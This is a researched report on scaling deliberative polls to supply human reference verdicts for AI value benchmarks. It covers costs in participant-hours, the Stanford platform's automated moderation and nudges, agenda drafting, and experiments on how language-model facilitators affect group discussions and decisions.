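# Scaling Public Deliberation to the Size of an AI Value Benchmark

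## How many verdicts a value benchmark needs and how few an assembly gives

A value benchmark is a fixed set of questions or scenarios, called benchmark items, that researchers put to a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to find out what it favours when human values are at stake. Many benchmarks pair each item with a reference verdict, a human judgment that the researchers treat as the standard, and a model scores well when its responses agree with these verdicts. The judgments mostly come from people who answered alone and fairly quickly, such as survey respondents, paid annotators or commenters on a web forum.

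Some researchers prefer deliberated verdicts, which come from people who have read about the question and talked it over in a structured discussion. But a citizens' assembly settles only a handful of issues in several days, while a benchmark has thousands of items.

### Where reference verdicts come from now

GlobalOpinionQA is a typical survey-based benchmark. It reuses 2,556 questions from two international surveys, the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. According to *SimBench* (2025), these surveys asked roughly 1,000 to 1,200 people per country. The reference for each question is the distribution of answers in a country. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) likewise uses 193 World Values Survey questions and treats the survey distributions as ground truth for judging how well a model represents a group.

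Other benchmarks get their verdicts elsewhere. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote 23,018 scoring criteria for 1,000 moral cases, with at least two people contributing to each case. The dataset behind *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) consists of 22,451 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where strangers judge whether the poster behaved badly, and it keeps all the individual judgments, not just the majority's. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced X-Value, which has 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages. Human annotators check each answer for faults such as one-sidedness or invented facts and label it appropriate or inappropriate. Five language models then recheck the answers that passed, and if at least four of them object, the annotators look again. Nobody in this procedure discusses an item with someone who disagrees about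 it.

A benchmark can also do without reference verdicts. VAL-Bench (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains 114,745 pairs of prompts extracted by a language model from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why sweatshops harm workers, and the other why they help. A second model judges whether the two responses take the same stance, and a consistent model scores high. Gupta and colleagues concede that a model could score high while holding values that many people find undesirable. EigenBench (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has language models judge one another's responses against a written list of principles, and gives more weight to the judges that themselves score well. This produces a ranking for any set of principles but leaves open which principles to pick. Finding out whether people would accept a model's stance still requires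 people's verdicts.

### The case for asking people after they have talked

The first complaint against quick answers is that they are unstable. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing only the most inconsistent raters flips the majority judgment about harm for nearly one prompt in five. This is good evidence that such labels are fragile but weaker evidence for deliberation, since a researcher could also stabilize a label by asking more people, or by asking the same people twice and discarding those who contradict themselves.

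A rating also records only which answer someone preferred, not why. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) argues that values take shape as people put them into words, so a quick rating may have no finished value to record. In its study, five computer science graduate students worked on how an assistant should respond to requests from a public dataset. When one of them saw the decisions behind an answer laid out, they realised how much it mattered to them that the model not present itself as human. Ranking the answers had not brought this out. The sample is small, though, and what helped was spelling out reasons, which a person can do alone.

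If the reference is whatever most people currently think, a model that resists a common prejudice loses points for it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) therefore treats preferences as evidence about the right standard, not as the standard itself. It points to the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts particular judgments, general principles and background theories until they fit together. Discussion with people who disagree is one way to get ordinary participants to do some of that adjusting.

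Political scientists already have an institution for this, the mini-public, a group that organisers choose to resemble a population and convene to deliberate on its behalf. The citizens' assembly is the best-known kind, but the Deliberative Poll matters most here because it produces numerical results. James Fishkin, who devised it, polls a random sample of people, gives them balanced briefing materials, has them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, and then polls them again. Nobody asks the groups to reach consensus. The difference between the two polls is the change in opinion, and the second poll gives the deliberated verdict.

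*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) makes the fullest case for using such results to judge AI. It argues that people who disagree about tax policy may still agree that a balanced discussion is a fair way to change someone's mind, so the standard does not require anyone to decide in advance which way opinion should move. It adds that participants learn something and, when they change their minds, do so mainly for reasons they accept.

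### The case against

Deliberated verdicts are attractive because Fishkin's method aims to find what the public would think under good conditions for thinking, but this also makes them unrepresentative. The actual public has not had the briefing or met the experts, so presenting these verdicts as its values in a benchmark would attribute to it opinions that it does not hold.

The largest Deliberative Poll so far shows how much opinions before and after deliberation can differ. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. According to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*, support for giving platform owners access to video capture in members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Support for requiring creators of spaces with repeated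 harassment to take a moderation course rose from 67% to 78%. A model that matched the participants' support for the first proposal after deliberation would be twelve points off their support a few days earlier.

The effect of deliberation on a benchmark depends on what the benchmark stores. The announcement gives before-and-after percentages for nine proposals, and support crossed 50% on only one, which would stop creators of such spaces from making money off them (49% to 54%). A benchmark that stores only the majority's yes or no would have changed on that proposal alone, while one that stores the full spread of answers would have changed on all nine. The lab chose these nine from 56 proposals on a single theme, so the ratio may not hold for other subjects.

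Deliberation also tends to narrow disagreement. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed four American Deliberative Polls and found that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. This is welcome if the aim is to learn what people would settle on, but it is a loss if a benchmark should preserve the real range of views. *Justice After Identity* warns that a single moderate answer can hide groups whose values are incompatible.

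Someone also has to choose the facts and arguments that participants read, and Hewitt and colleagues admit that no one can make this choice from a neutral standpoint. They note that the method comes out of Western liberal democracy and that its results become outdated. For example, they left out immigration questions because the relevant facts had changed within a few years of the poll. A thousand-item benchmark on deliberated verdicts would need a thousand sets of balanced arguments, and repeat discussions as they went out of date.

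These objections limit what a deliberated verdict can show more than they defeat the idea. A survey is the better reference for whether a model answers as people in Brazil now answer, while a deliberated verdict suits the question of whether it answers in a way people would stand by after hearing the other side. A Deliberative Poll yields both, since every participant answers once before the discussion and again after it, and a benchmark could publish the two side by side.

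### Benchmarks that already use deliberation data

For each of its 65 policy proposals, Hewitt and colleagues' DeliberationBench uses the average opinion change that a poll produced as its reference, so despite its name it is not the kind of benchmark discussed here. The proposals come from the four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023, and about half concern how chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each to one of six models and one of twelve topics. Three quarters discussed the topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest, as a control, chatted with it about travel.

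Opinions tended to move in the same direction after the policy chats as in the Deliberative Polls. This association was statistically significant for both the general political questions (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), and the control group showed none. The chats resembled the polls only in the average direction of change, however. They slightly increased the spread of opinion, which the polls had reduced, and left the partisan gap roughly unchanged. So the benchmark scores a model's influence on its users rather than comparing its verdicts with the deliberators'. Its makers advise against using it as a training target.

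Kaushal and Singh (2026) use the same name, *DeliberationBench*, for a different benchmark. In theirs, language models deliberated with one another on 270 questions, with no human deliberators. Picking the best single answer won 82.5% of the time, against 13.8% for the best deliberation procedure.

Two further projects use Deliberative Polls to test simulated people. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) uses the 526 voters in America in One Room, a 2019 poll, as its human baseline. Models play respondents with the voters' demographic profiles and answer before and after a briefing, to test whether their answers change as the humans' did. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares whole simulated discussions with a real poll. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) rates how fairly models summarise people's opinions. None of these projects compares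 a model's own answers, item by item, with what people concluded after discussing the item.

### What one room can do

The best records of how much deliberation fits into an hour come from the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which runs software-moderated video discussions. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) define the smallest unit, a room, as typically 8 to 15 people who discuss one agenda for an hour. An agenda usually has three to six items. Recorded instructions take about five minutes, so a room with four items has just under 14 minutes for each. In a group of ten, each person has less than a minute and a half to speak per item. If the group also spends 15 minutes drafting questions for an expert panel, each item gets ten minutes.

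Deliberation effort can be measured in participant-hours, each of which is one person spending one hour in a room. The 32-country forum assigned 7,863 people to 890 rooms, where they spent a total of 19,060 participant-hours. (Meta reports a smaller sample, 6,488, since published counts normally leave out people who did not complete both surveys.) The forum considered 56 proposals, so each took about 340 participant-hours. At that rate, a benchmark of 5,000 items would take 1.7 million participant-hours.

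No benchmark would copy that design, because it gathered thousands of opinions on every proposal where a benchmark could manage with far fewer. The obvious saving is to give different items to different groups. The sum is then simple:

participant-hours = items × groups per item × people per group × hours per room ÷ items per room

A benchmark of 5,000 items would need 3,750 one-hour rooms if three groups of ten discussed each item and each room covered four items. That is 37,500 participant-hours, or 7.5 per item. The total is about twice that of the 32-country forum and more than half of the roughly 61,300 participant-hours recorded in the platform's 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants between April 2020 and December 2025. The average person assigned to the forum spent 2.4 hours in its rooms, so at that rate the benchmark would need about 15,500 people.

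Three groups, or thirty people, give a percentage with a standard error of about nine points when opinion is evenly divided, and more if group members influence one another. The verdict on a close item would therefore be uncertain by roughly as much as the forum's discussions shifted opinion. Twenty groups would provide 200 people, the low end for a traditional in-person Deliberative Poll, and cut the standard error to about 3.5 points. They would also require 25,000 rooms and 250,000 participant-hours, four times the platform's recorded total.

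The table applies both settings to published benchmark sizes. VAL-Bench appears only for its scale, since it uses no human verdicts.

| Benchmark | Items | Participant-hours, 3 groups per item | Participant-hours, 20 groups per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoReBench | 1,000 | 7,500 | 50,000 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 2,556 | 19,170 | 127,800 |
| X-Value | 4,750 | 35,625 | 237,500 |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset | 22,451 | about 168,000 | about 1.1 million |
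| VAL-Bench | 114,745 | about 861,000 | about 5.7 million |

GlobalOpinionQA, at three groups per item, would cost almost exactly what the 32-country forum spent on its 56 proposals. An organisation with Meta's resources could afford a benchmark of that size, but no budget that anyone has so far put into deliberation would cover the larger ones.

### Four ways to close the gap

Organisers can make each hour of deliberation cheaper, without changing the number of hours, by using software to moderate or by letting people write their contributions whenever it suits them.

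They can shorten the discussion. Having each room discuss eight items instead of four would halve the example's total to 18,750 participant-hours and leave about seven minutes per item.

Groups can deliberate on fewer items. People may agree on many items once the wording is clear, and a survey might be enough for those. If a fifth of the 5,000 items turned out to be contested, groups would have 1,000 to discuss, which would take 7,500 participant-hours at the original pace.

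Or they can use a statistical model or a language model to predict, from the discussed items, what groups would probably have concluded about the rest. The human effort then depends on how many examples the predictor needs, so the benchmark can grow without more group discussions.

Because the savings multiply, discussing eight items per room and only a fifth of the items overall reduces the example to 3,750 participant-hours, fewer than the 4,219 that the platform recorded for a single American poll on climate and energy in 2021. But each person then has about forty seconds to speak on an item, and four in five verdicts come from people who never discussed the question.

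## How a platform runs a discussion group without a human moderator

A human moderator in every room of the running example would add 3,750 hours of work, and the moderators would need training first. Alice Siu of Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy said in Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) that training thousands of them would be too hard. The Stanford platform instead uses an automated moderator, software that manages turns, time and the agenda.

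Fishkin's method suits automated moderation because its moderators do very little. Under the guidelines that Gelauff and colleagues turned into software, moderators must not give opinions, add information, correct false statements or push for agreement. They mostly handle procedure, such as getting quiet people to speak and finishing on time. The software does this with recordings and prewritten text, whereas the language models that some researchers use as facilitators write their own messages. In a randomized Finnish experiment, opinions shifted by similar amounts with and without a human moderator.

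### Getting people into rooms

Organisers at first sent each participant a link to a particular room, but they could not predict who would turn up, so it was hard to keep the rooms a similar size. Since 2021 they have been able to send everyone the same link to a set of identical rooms. The software fills one room at a time, picking people at random from those who have arrived. It starts a new room only when enough people are waiting to reach a minimum size, and moves on to the next once the room reaches its ideal size. Organisers set both sizes. After a cut-off time, only an administrator can place a latecomer.

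The assignment is random only among people who come on time. Latecomers tend to end up together in the last rooms, which could therefore differ from the others, for example by having more people with small children or bad connections. This hardly affects a large poll, in which many rooms discuss the same agenda. But the running example has 1,250 agendas with three rooms each, so a room full of latecomers would account for a third of the verdict on each of its items.

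An administrator starts the discussion when enough people are present. Participants may see a welcome video. They then learn what the buttons do and introduce themselves, which also lets them practise speaking.

### Turns, silence and the clock

The group then works through its agenda. Each item is usually a proposal with arguments for and against it that the organisers have vetted. Sharing4Good's *Online Deliberation Platform* gives the example of an agenda on electoral reform, with an item on moving all primary elections to after Labor Day. A video introduces the item, and the arguments appear next to it.

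Microphones are off by default. A participant who clicks "Request to Speak" gets 45 seconds. If someone else is already talking, the participant joins a queue that everyone can see. After a turn, the speaker can rejoin at the back. The developers also tried a weighted queue that divided speaking time slightly more equally, but chose the visible one because people could understand it.

Anyone can interrupt the speaker for 15 seconds. Both people can be heard during that time, and the speaker's timer pauses. The person who interrupted must then wait 15 seconds before interrupting again. People use this to report sound problems or ask for an urgent clarification.

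If nobody speaks for 20 seconds (30 in an earlier account of the platform), everyone gets a nudge, a pop-up that encourages them to contribute. A person who has been silent for about 180 seconds gets an individual nudge. The software picks the text at random from up to 20 versions in each language. Some include the person's name, and others include a question about the listed argument that the group has discussed least. The software uses a live transcript to estimate which argument that is.

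Participants can also decide when to move on. Anyone can start a private poll, which passes if at least two people vote in favour and they make up more than half of the responses. People who don't respond aren't counted, so two votes can end an item in a room of ten if no more than one person votes against. A benchmark would then record a verdict on an item that most of the room may not have finished discussing. Organisers can turn on an experimental setting that requires a larger majority.

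The software prompts the group at 90% and 100% of an item's allotted time to consider moving on. At 120% it ends the item, closing the queue to new speakers but letting those already in it finish. The last item ends at 100% so that all rooms finish together.

At the start of each item, the software takes the time left in the session, subtracts 15 minutes if the group will be writing questions for experts, and divides the rest among the remaining items in proportion to their planned lengths. Suppose a group has 55 minutes for four items of equal planned length and will not write questions. Each item is first allotted 13.75 minutes. If the group finishes the first item in seven minutes, 48 minutes remain and the other three items get 16 minutes each. The table shows a group that uses all the time allotted to every item. It leaves out the extra time that people still in the queue would take.

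| Item | Minutes left at the start | Allotted minutes | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 13.75 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 38.5 | 12.8 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 11.6 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The last item gets little more than half as much time as the first. Organisers usually fix the order of the items, so if all three rooms used the same order, some verdicts in the benchmark would consistently rest on less discussion than others. Giving each room a different order would spread the shorter discussions across more items.

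### Choosing questions for the experts

When the discussion ends, each participant can submit one question for the expert panel, and everyone ranks the submissions. The software combines the rankings with a Borda score. In the standard version, with eight questions, each first-place ranking is worth seven points, second place six, and so on down to zero for last place. A question that everyone ranks second therefore beats one that half the group ranks first and the other half last.

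The group discusses the questions in order of score, and whoever wrote a question can revise it. About three minutes before the end, everyone ranks the questions again to choose one for the panel. They then vote again to choose a second, so they can avoid one that overlaps with the first.

When the room discussions end, another program groups similar questions from all the rooms and produces a short list for the panel. The list can contain participants' own questions or ones that a language model has written to represent a group of similar ones. The process takes minutes, so participants can go straight to the panel, and fewer drop out.

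This step scales badly to a benchmark. In the running example, each three rooms that share an agenda would produce a set of six questions, and each of the 1,250 sets would need its own panel. Dropping the panel would free the 15 minutes for discussion, but participants could no longer question an expert.

### Who deals with abuse

The software transcribes speech as people talk, scores the text for toxicity and checks it against a list of words for each language. If the score is too high or a listed word appears, it files a report. Participants can also report each other for being abusive or off-topic. In either case, the software polls everyone in the room except the person reported and anyone who reported them, then passes the result to human supervisors. They can message the person, stop them from speaking for a while or remove them permanently.

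The platform used to give the group more power. In 2020, according to Stanford HAI, the software cut a speaker off for a few minutes if a majority of the others agreed that the remark was offensive. Gelauff and colleagues now want a human involved in most uses of AI during a live discussion, and are especially cautious about uses whose effects would be hard to reverse.

This makes sense for a benchmark of values because many items would concern abuse, violence or prejudice, and a person describing an insult may use the same words as a person delivering one. Speech recognition also makes mistakes. Letting the group vote would not solve these problems, since the majority may just dislike an unpopular opinion, and silencing the person who holds it would bias the verdict.

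The platform doesn't need a moderator in each room, but it still needs staff. A few administrators usually watch all the rooms on one screen that shows how many people are in each room, what stage the discussion has reached and how long ago someone last spoke. Helpers observe discussions, and a helpdesk handles technical problems.

### Whether nudges work

The software randomly withholds some nudges, typically 15%, which lets researchers measure the effect of nudging. Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) studied individual nudges in 1,368 English-language rooms in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*. People asked to speak within 30 seconds after 10.4% of the 27,899 nudges sent, compared with 6.4% of the 5,222 withheld.

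This is a 65% increase, but it amounts to only about one extra request for every 25 nudges. The first nudge works best, and a request follows it about 15% of the time. The fourth makes almost no difference.

The researchers also examined whether people who speak after a nudge say anything useful. They had GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, rate contributions from 1 to 5 on whether they gave examples, introduced new ideas, built on earlier remarks and were likely to improve the discussion that followed. To check the ratings, eight research assistants scored 30 contributions, and the researchers measured how close each score came to the average of the other assistants. GPT-4 came closer than a single assistant did. Pairs of assistants came closer than GPT-4 on whether contributions gave examples, and groups of three came closer on all four criteria.

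The assistants' agreement with each other was only weak to moderate, so the ratings are a rough measure at best. GPT-4 was also stricter than the assistants, by 0.64 points on examples and 0.42 on new ideas, though this matters less when comparing two sets of contributions that it rated in the same way. The method is cheap enough to use everywhere. It cost under $4 for a 45-minute discussion, and would cost at most about $20,000 for all the hour-long rooms in the running example. *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* likewise found that a group of models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, but recommended keeping a human coder alongside the models to score counterarguments.

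Contributions after a nudge scored 0.03 to 0.07 points higher than those after a withheld nudge. Nudged contributions offered slightly fewer examples and new ideas than all other contributions, but nudges mostly go to people who speak little, and those people score lower in general. This second difference nearly vanished when the researchers compared nudged and other contributions from the same person, across 607 participants.

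This is decent evidence that nudges do not fill the discussion with empty remarks. It is weaker evidence about the extra contributions nudges prompt, because roughly three in five requests after a nudge would have come anyway, and the average combines both kinds. It also does not show that nudges change what people conclude. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examines more generally why opinions change, by linking transcripts from a 2021 event to participants' survey answers.

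A software fault affects the platform's data from February 2025 to February 2026. Participants did not see the nudges during that time, although the logs recorded them as shown. Deliberations on topics from AI agents to waste management still went ahead, so the format can work without nudges, but nobody has reported whether participation became less equal.

### Where the system breaks

Attendance is the most obvious weakness. Joining from home takes little commitment, so it is easy to drop out. The 32-country forum scheduled about five hours of discussion for a typical participant, but the average person spent less than half that time in its rooms. In the nudge study, rooms held 7.7 people on average, slightly fewer than the platform's developers intend. With rooms of that average size, the running example would have about 23 people per item instead of 30, and some rooms would be much smaller.

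Poor connections make this worse. A participant can lose a turn when the connection drops, and others may not hear them properly. The helpdesk can check which browser the person uses and listen to short recordings, and people without video appear as an avatar. But someone with slow internet, little experience with computers or no quiet room at home is still at a disadvantage. Organisers can offer training and pay for better internet or childcare. If they do not, the people who remain may no longer resemble the population the benchmark is meant to represent.

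The software also doesn't correct false statements. This follows the rule for in-person moderators and keeps the software from taking sides, but it leaves corrections to other participants, the listed arguments or the experts. Suppose an item asks whether a chatbot should tell a user that a herbal remedy is useless, and a participant confidently claims that trials have proved it works. If nobody in the group knows better and there is no expert panel, the group may base its verdict on the false claim.

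Finally, the discussion depends heavily on the agenda. Participants can raise other arguments, but the screen and the nudges draw attention only to those on the agenda. *Supporting Reflective Public Thought with ConsiderIt* describes a website where participants write the arguments for and against and adopt each other's. This saves the organisers work, but a group of ten may miss important arguments, and different groups would judge the same item on different information.

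### Writing balanced agendas for 5,000 items

Existing deliberations put a lot of preparation into a few topics. Policy experts from both parties and an advisory committee wrote and checked a briefing booklet on five issues for the 2019 poll America in One Room, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects. A more recent forum on AI in four countries centred on ten basic questions, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Even for a student-run event in 2021, members of a university course had to come up with the topics and write the surveys, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students put deliberative democracy into action*.

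Nobody seems to have published how many hours an agenda takes to prepare, but a rough estimate for 5,000 items is 15,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. With three arguments on each side, the items need 30,000 arguments. Drafting takes 10,000 hours if a writer spends two hours on each item, and checking takes another 5,000 if two reviewers with opposing views each spend five minutes on every argument. The total is two-fifths of the time that participants would spend in the rooms, and each hour would cost more because the work requires people who know the subjects. If the three rooms for each item used three different languages, someone would also have to check 60,000 translated arguments.

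A language model could draft the arguments quickly, leaving mainly the 5,000 hours of checking. Gelauff and colleagues see potential in this if human experts vet the drafts. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) proposes choosing arguments for Deliberative Polls by rules that users can adjust and outsiders can audit. It also includes a test of whether the two sides are balanced.

Checking a draft agenda is easier than writing one. However, a reviewer who can see that an argument is wrong or unfairly worded will find it much harder to notice that the best argument for one side is missing, especially after reading hundreds of plausible lists. Human writers also omit arguments, but if many people write the agendas, their biases may partly cancel out. A single model could omit the same kind of argument across all 5,000 items. The benchmark would then be partly circular, because a model would have influenced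 the human verdicts that researchers use to judge models.

Reviewers could reduce this risk by writing down the strongest arguments on each side before seeing the draft, which would take longer but make omissions easier to spot. Organisers could also use several models from different developers, although models trained on similar text may share blind spots.

The only direct test is whether changing the source of the agenda changes the verdicts. Organisers could have experts and a model each write agendas for the same 200 items, and assign three rooms to each version. This would take 300 rooms and 3,000 participant-hours, 8% of the running example's total. With thirty people per version, a difference on any single item could easily be due to chance. Across 200 items, though, the test could probably detect an average shift of about three percentage points towards the side the model favours.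 If the test showed such a shift, the organisers would have to change how they draft the agendas or pay experts to write the remaining 4,800.

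## Language models as live facilitators

The Stanford platform's software nudges people who stay silent, but only with prewritten messages. An LLM facilitator is a language model that processes the whole conversation and writes new messages to fit it, so unlike the Stanford software, it can point out that nobody has answered a question from five minutes ago. The Habermas Machine drafts statements for a group to approve, whereas an LLM facilitator writes messages during the discussion.

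The organisers in the running example would want to know whether such a facilitator improves the verdicts and whether the verdicts would still be the participants' own.

### Deciding when to write

A facilitator that commented on everything would take over the discussion, so it needs a rule for when to stay silent. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, split facilitation between two calls to OpenAI's GPT-5. Their system checks the group's text chat every ten seconds. If there is a new message, the first call scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging someone who has contributed little, and playing devil's advocate.

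GPT-5 scores them using a written guide. A summary scores higher when people are discussing several points at once or repeating themselves. A nudge scores higher when someone has been silent for the last eight to ten messages, and a devil's-advocate message scores higher when everyone has agreed quickly without considering alternatives. All three score lower at the start of a discussion or if the facilitator has recently done the same thing.

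The system acts only if the highest score is above 70, the top of the band that the guide labels "moderate need". The second call then writes a message of at most 75 words. Before posting, the system checks the chat again. If anyone has written in the meantime, it discards the draft and starts over.

Suppose two members of a group of three have agreed on an answer and the third has only said hello. The first call might score a summary at 40, a nudge at 85 and a devil's-advocate message at 75, so the second call drafts a nudge. If the third member posts something while GPT-5 is writing, the nudge never appears. The devil's-advocate message may then score highest in the next round.

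Much therefore depends on the guide and the threshold, which Córdova and colleagues set with the help of pilot conversations. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a facilitator that instead learned from records of human deliberation. The researchers expected people to disagree about whether an intervention was right, because professional facilitators disagree about what facilitation is for. Some want the parties to feel recognised, for example, while others want to manage a negotiation between the parties' interests.

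### When there is a right answer to find

Córdova and colleagues tested their system on a hidden-profile task, a puzzle in which the group has enough information to find the best option but no single member does. They put 414 people into 138 groups of three, and each group chose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten attributes, rated "average", "good" or "exceptional", and the right choice had the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw four attributes, and each member also saw two that the others did not. Each member's information favoured a different candidate. After a chat of at least five minutes, the members voted separately and earned a bonus if all three chose correctly.

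Groups with a facilitator succeeded 56.5% of the time (26 of 46), compared with 32.6% for groups without one (15 of 46). The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or messaged each member privately. The facilitator did not have the candidates' ratings, so it could not have revealed the answer. But there were few groups, and the odds of success could plausibly have risen by as little as 15% or as much as sixfold.

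Part of the gain may also come from more agreement rather than better reasoning. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, so a facilitator could turn a failure into a success just by helping two members who had found the right candidate persuade the third. Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, and they wrote nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice. A Deliberative Poll does not seek consensus, so this kind of help would not suit a benchmark that followed Fishkin's method.

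In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) got a different result from a similar puzzle. They gave 281 five-person groups ten minutes to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a message urging them to share what they knew, some had an untrained human facilitator, and some had OpenAI's older GPT-4o as facilitator.

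The groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than the groups that worked alone, and 2.5 more than those with a human facilitator. But only 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups that worked alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra facts hardly changed which city the evidence favoured. If every group had chosen by counting the good and bad points it mentioned, 63% of the groups with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city, compared with 60% of those that worked alone.

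The two experiments differed in many ways at once:

| | Choosing a professor | Choosing a city |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 3 | 5 |
| Favourite before discussion | A different candidate for each member | The same wrong city for everyone |
| Facilitator | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| When it wrote | When a score passed 70 | Every 90 seconds and when addressed |
| Told who held which kind of information | Yes | No |
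| Argued against an emerging consensus | Yes | No |
| Bonus for a correct choice | Yes | No |
| Correct decision | All three members chose it | Most members reported it as the group's choice |

The experiments can't show which difference mattered most, but the members' starting opinions are a likely explanation. In the hiring task, one member's information favoured the right candidate, so that member had a reason to defend the candidate. In the city task, everyone started with the same wrong favourite, and facts about that city were more strongly associated with the final choices than facts about the best city.

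In the hiring task, GPT-5 had an advantage that the organisers of a benchmark could not give it. Its instructions listed who held which kind of information, for example that one member knew about the candidates' teaching. In a discussion of whether a chatbot should tell parents that their child has mentioned self-harm, the organisers would not know which participant had once worked on a crisis line.

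### When there is no right answer

A participant who has worked on a crisis line may know how teenagers react when they expect someone to call their parents, and a facilitator that prompts that participant to share this could improve the discussion. But the group must still weigh the child's safety against the child's privacy, and no fact a participant could share would settle that.

The charity experiments in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) are closer to this situation. In groups of three, 879 people decided how to divide a real $7,200 among nine charities. Each group held three five-minute text discussions, each about three of the charities, and members chose their own percentages before and after each one. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the final payment.

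The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three models given the same short instructions. In the second, with 675 people, each group had three discussions in random order: one without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarised, and one with a facilitator that looked for problems such as agreement without reasons.

Agreement on a scale of 0 to 100 rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the problem-spotting one. The differences between these conditions were not statistically significant. Facilitators had little room to increase agreement, since at least half of the discussions without one ended in complete agreement.

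People's decisions did change. They gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Both differences were significant enough (p < 0.001) to survive a correction for the eighteen comparisons made, across nine charities and two facilitators. But Parisi and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory, and the largest of eighteen differences probably overstates the true effect.

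The instructions did not favour or oppose any charity. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the shifts came from the facilitators repeating the percentages that participants proposed, including unusual ones. This may have made an unusual proposal look like a serious option.

One chat with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash shows how this can happen. A participant suggested 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for one that houses orphans. Another had given each animal charity 50% but was willing to change. Gemini restated both proposals, and the first participant then offered to give each animal charity 50% too. Gemini asked the group whether it would accept 50%, 50% and nothing for the orphans, and all three agreed. Gemini had also asked twice whether anyone wanted to give the orphans something, so the group might have agreed on the same split without Gemini.

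A model can also introduce its own proposals. In another chat, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini offered three divisions before any participant had suggested one, and the first person to reply picked "option b". Percentages may be unusually easy to influence this way, so verdicts on yes-or-no items might change less.

### Feeling included and being included

Participants in the second charity experiment clearly preferred having a facilitator. When they explained why, they mentioned inclusion in 196 comments. One participant wrote that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard".

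The transcripts show no such improvement. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality as the variance in how many messages each member wrote. It was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the problem-spotting one, so facilitators did not consistently reduce it. Groups with a facilitator also wrote slightly fewer messages, 14 per discussion instead of 15. It is doubtful that participants even felt more included, because they rated how far they felt heard at 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one. The comments about inclusion came only from people who had named a facilitator as their favourite.

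Participants may have liked some facilitators more partly because they wrote more. In the first experiment, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 530 words per five-minute discussion, while the three people together wrote fewer than 120. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 226 words and left people slightly more room, and participants liked it least. Reading 530 words aloud at an ordinary pace would take up about three and a half minutes of a five-minute video discussion.

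Facilitators can even out participation if they concentrate on it. In the city experiment, every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of the groups without a facilitator. GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, and human facilitators did so in 25%. Some people welcomed this, but one said it "made me feel a bit pressured". The problem-spotting facilitator in the charity experiment focused less on quiet members, and only 277 of the 1,682 problems it flagged were about uneven participation.

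Rule-based software can have the same effect. Kim, Eun and colleagues (2021), in *Moderator Chatbot for Deliberative Discussion*, built a chatbot that prompted quiet members during discussions of ethical dilemmas, such as what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash, and participation became more even. These topics are closer to a value benchmark than any others here, but only 12 groups took part, and Kim and colleagues warn that the chatbot may not suit divisive political or religious topics.

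### What steering does to a benchmark

A hidden-profile task has a correct answer, so researchers can check whether a facilitator helped the group or misled it. They can't do this with a value item. If a facilitator moves a verdict by five points, the verdict alone doesn't show whether it drew out a neglected argument or merely repeated someone's odd suggestion.

Adding more rooms would reduce the chance error in each verdict but not the shift, so the distorted verdicts would appear more certain.

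The distortion is worse if it favours the models that the benchmark is meant to judge. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found this kind of distortion when people sorted quotes from community conversations by theme. Some of the 410 participants saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1. They were free to reject every suggestion, but they accepted so many that the overall distribution of labels changed. Models then scored significantly higher against these labels than against labels that people had chosen unaided.

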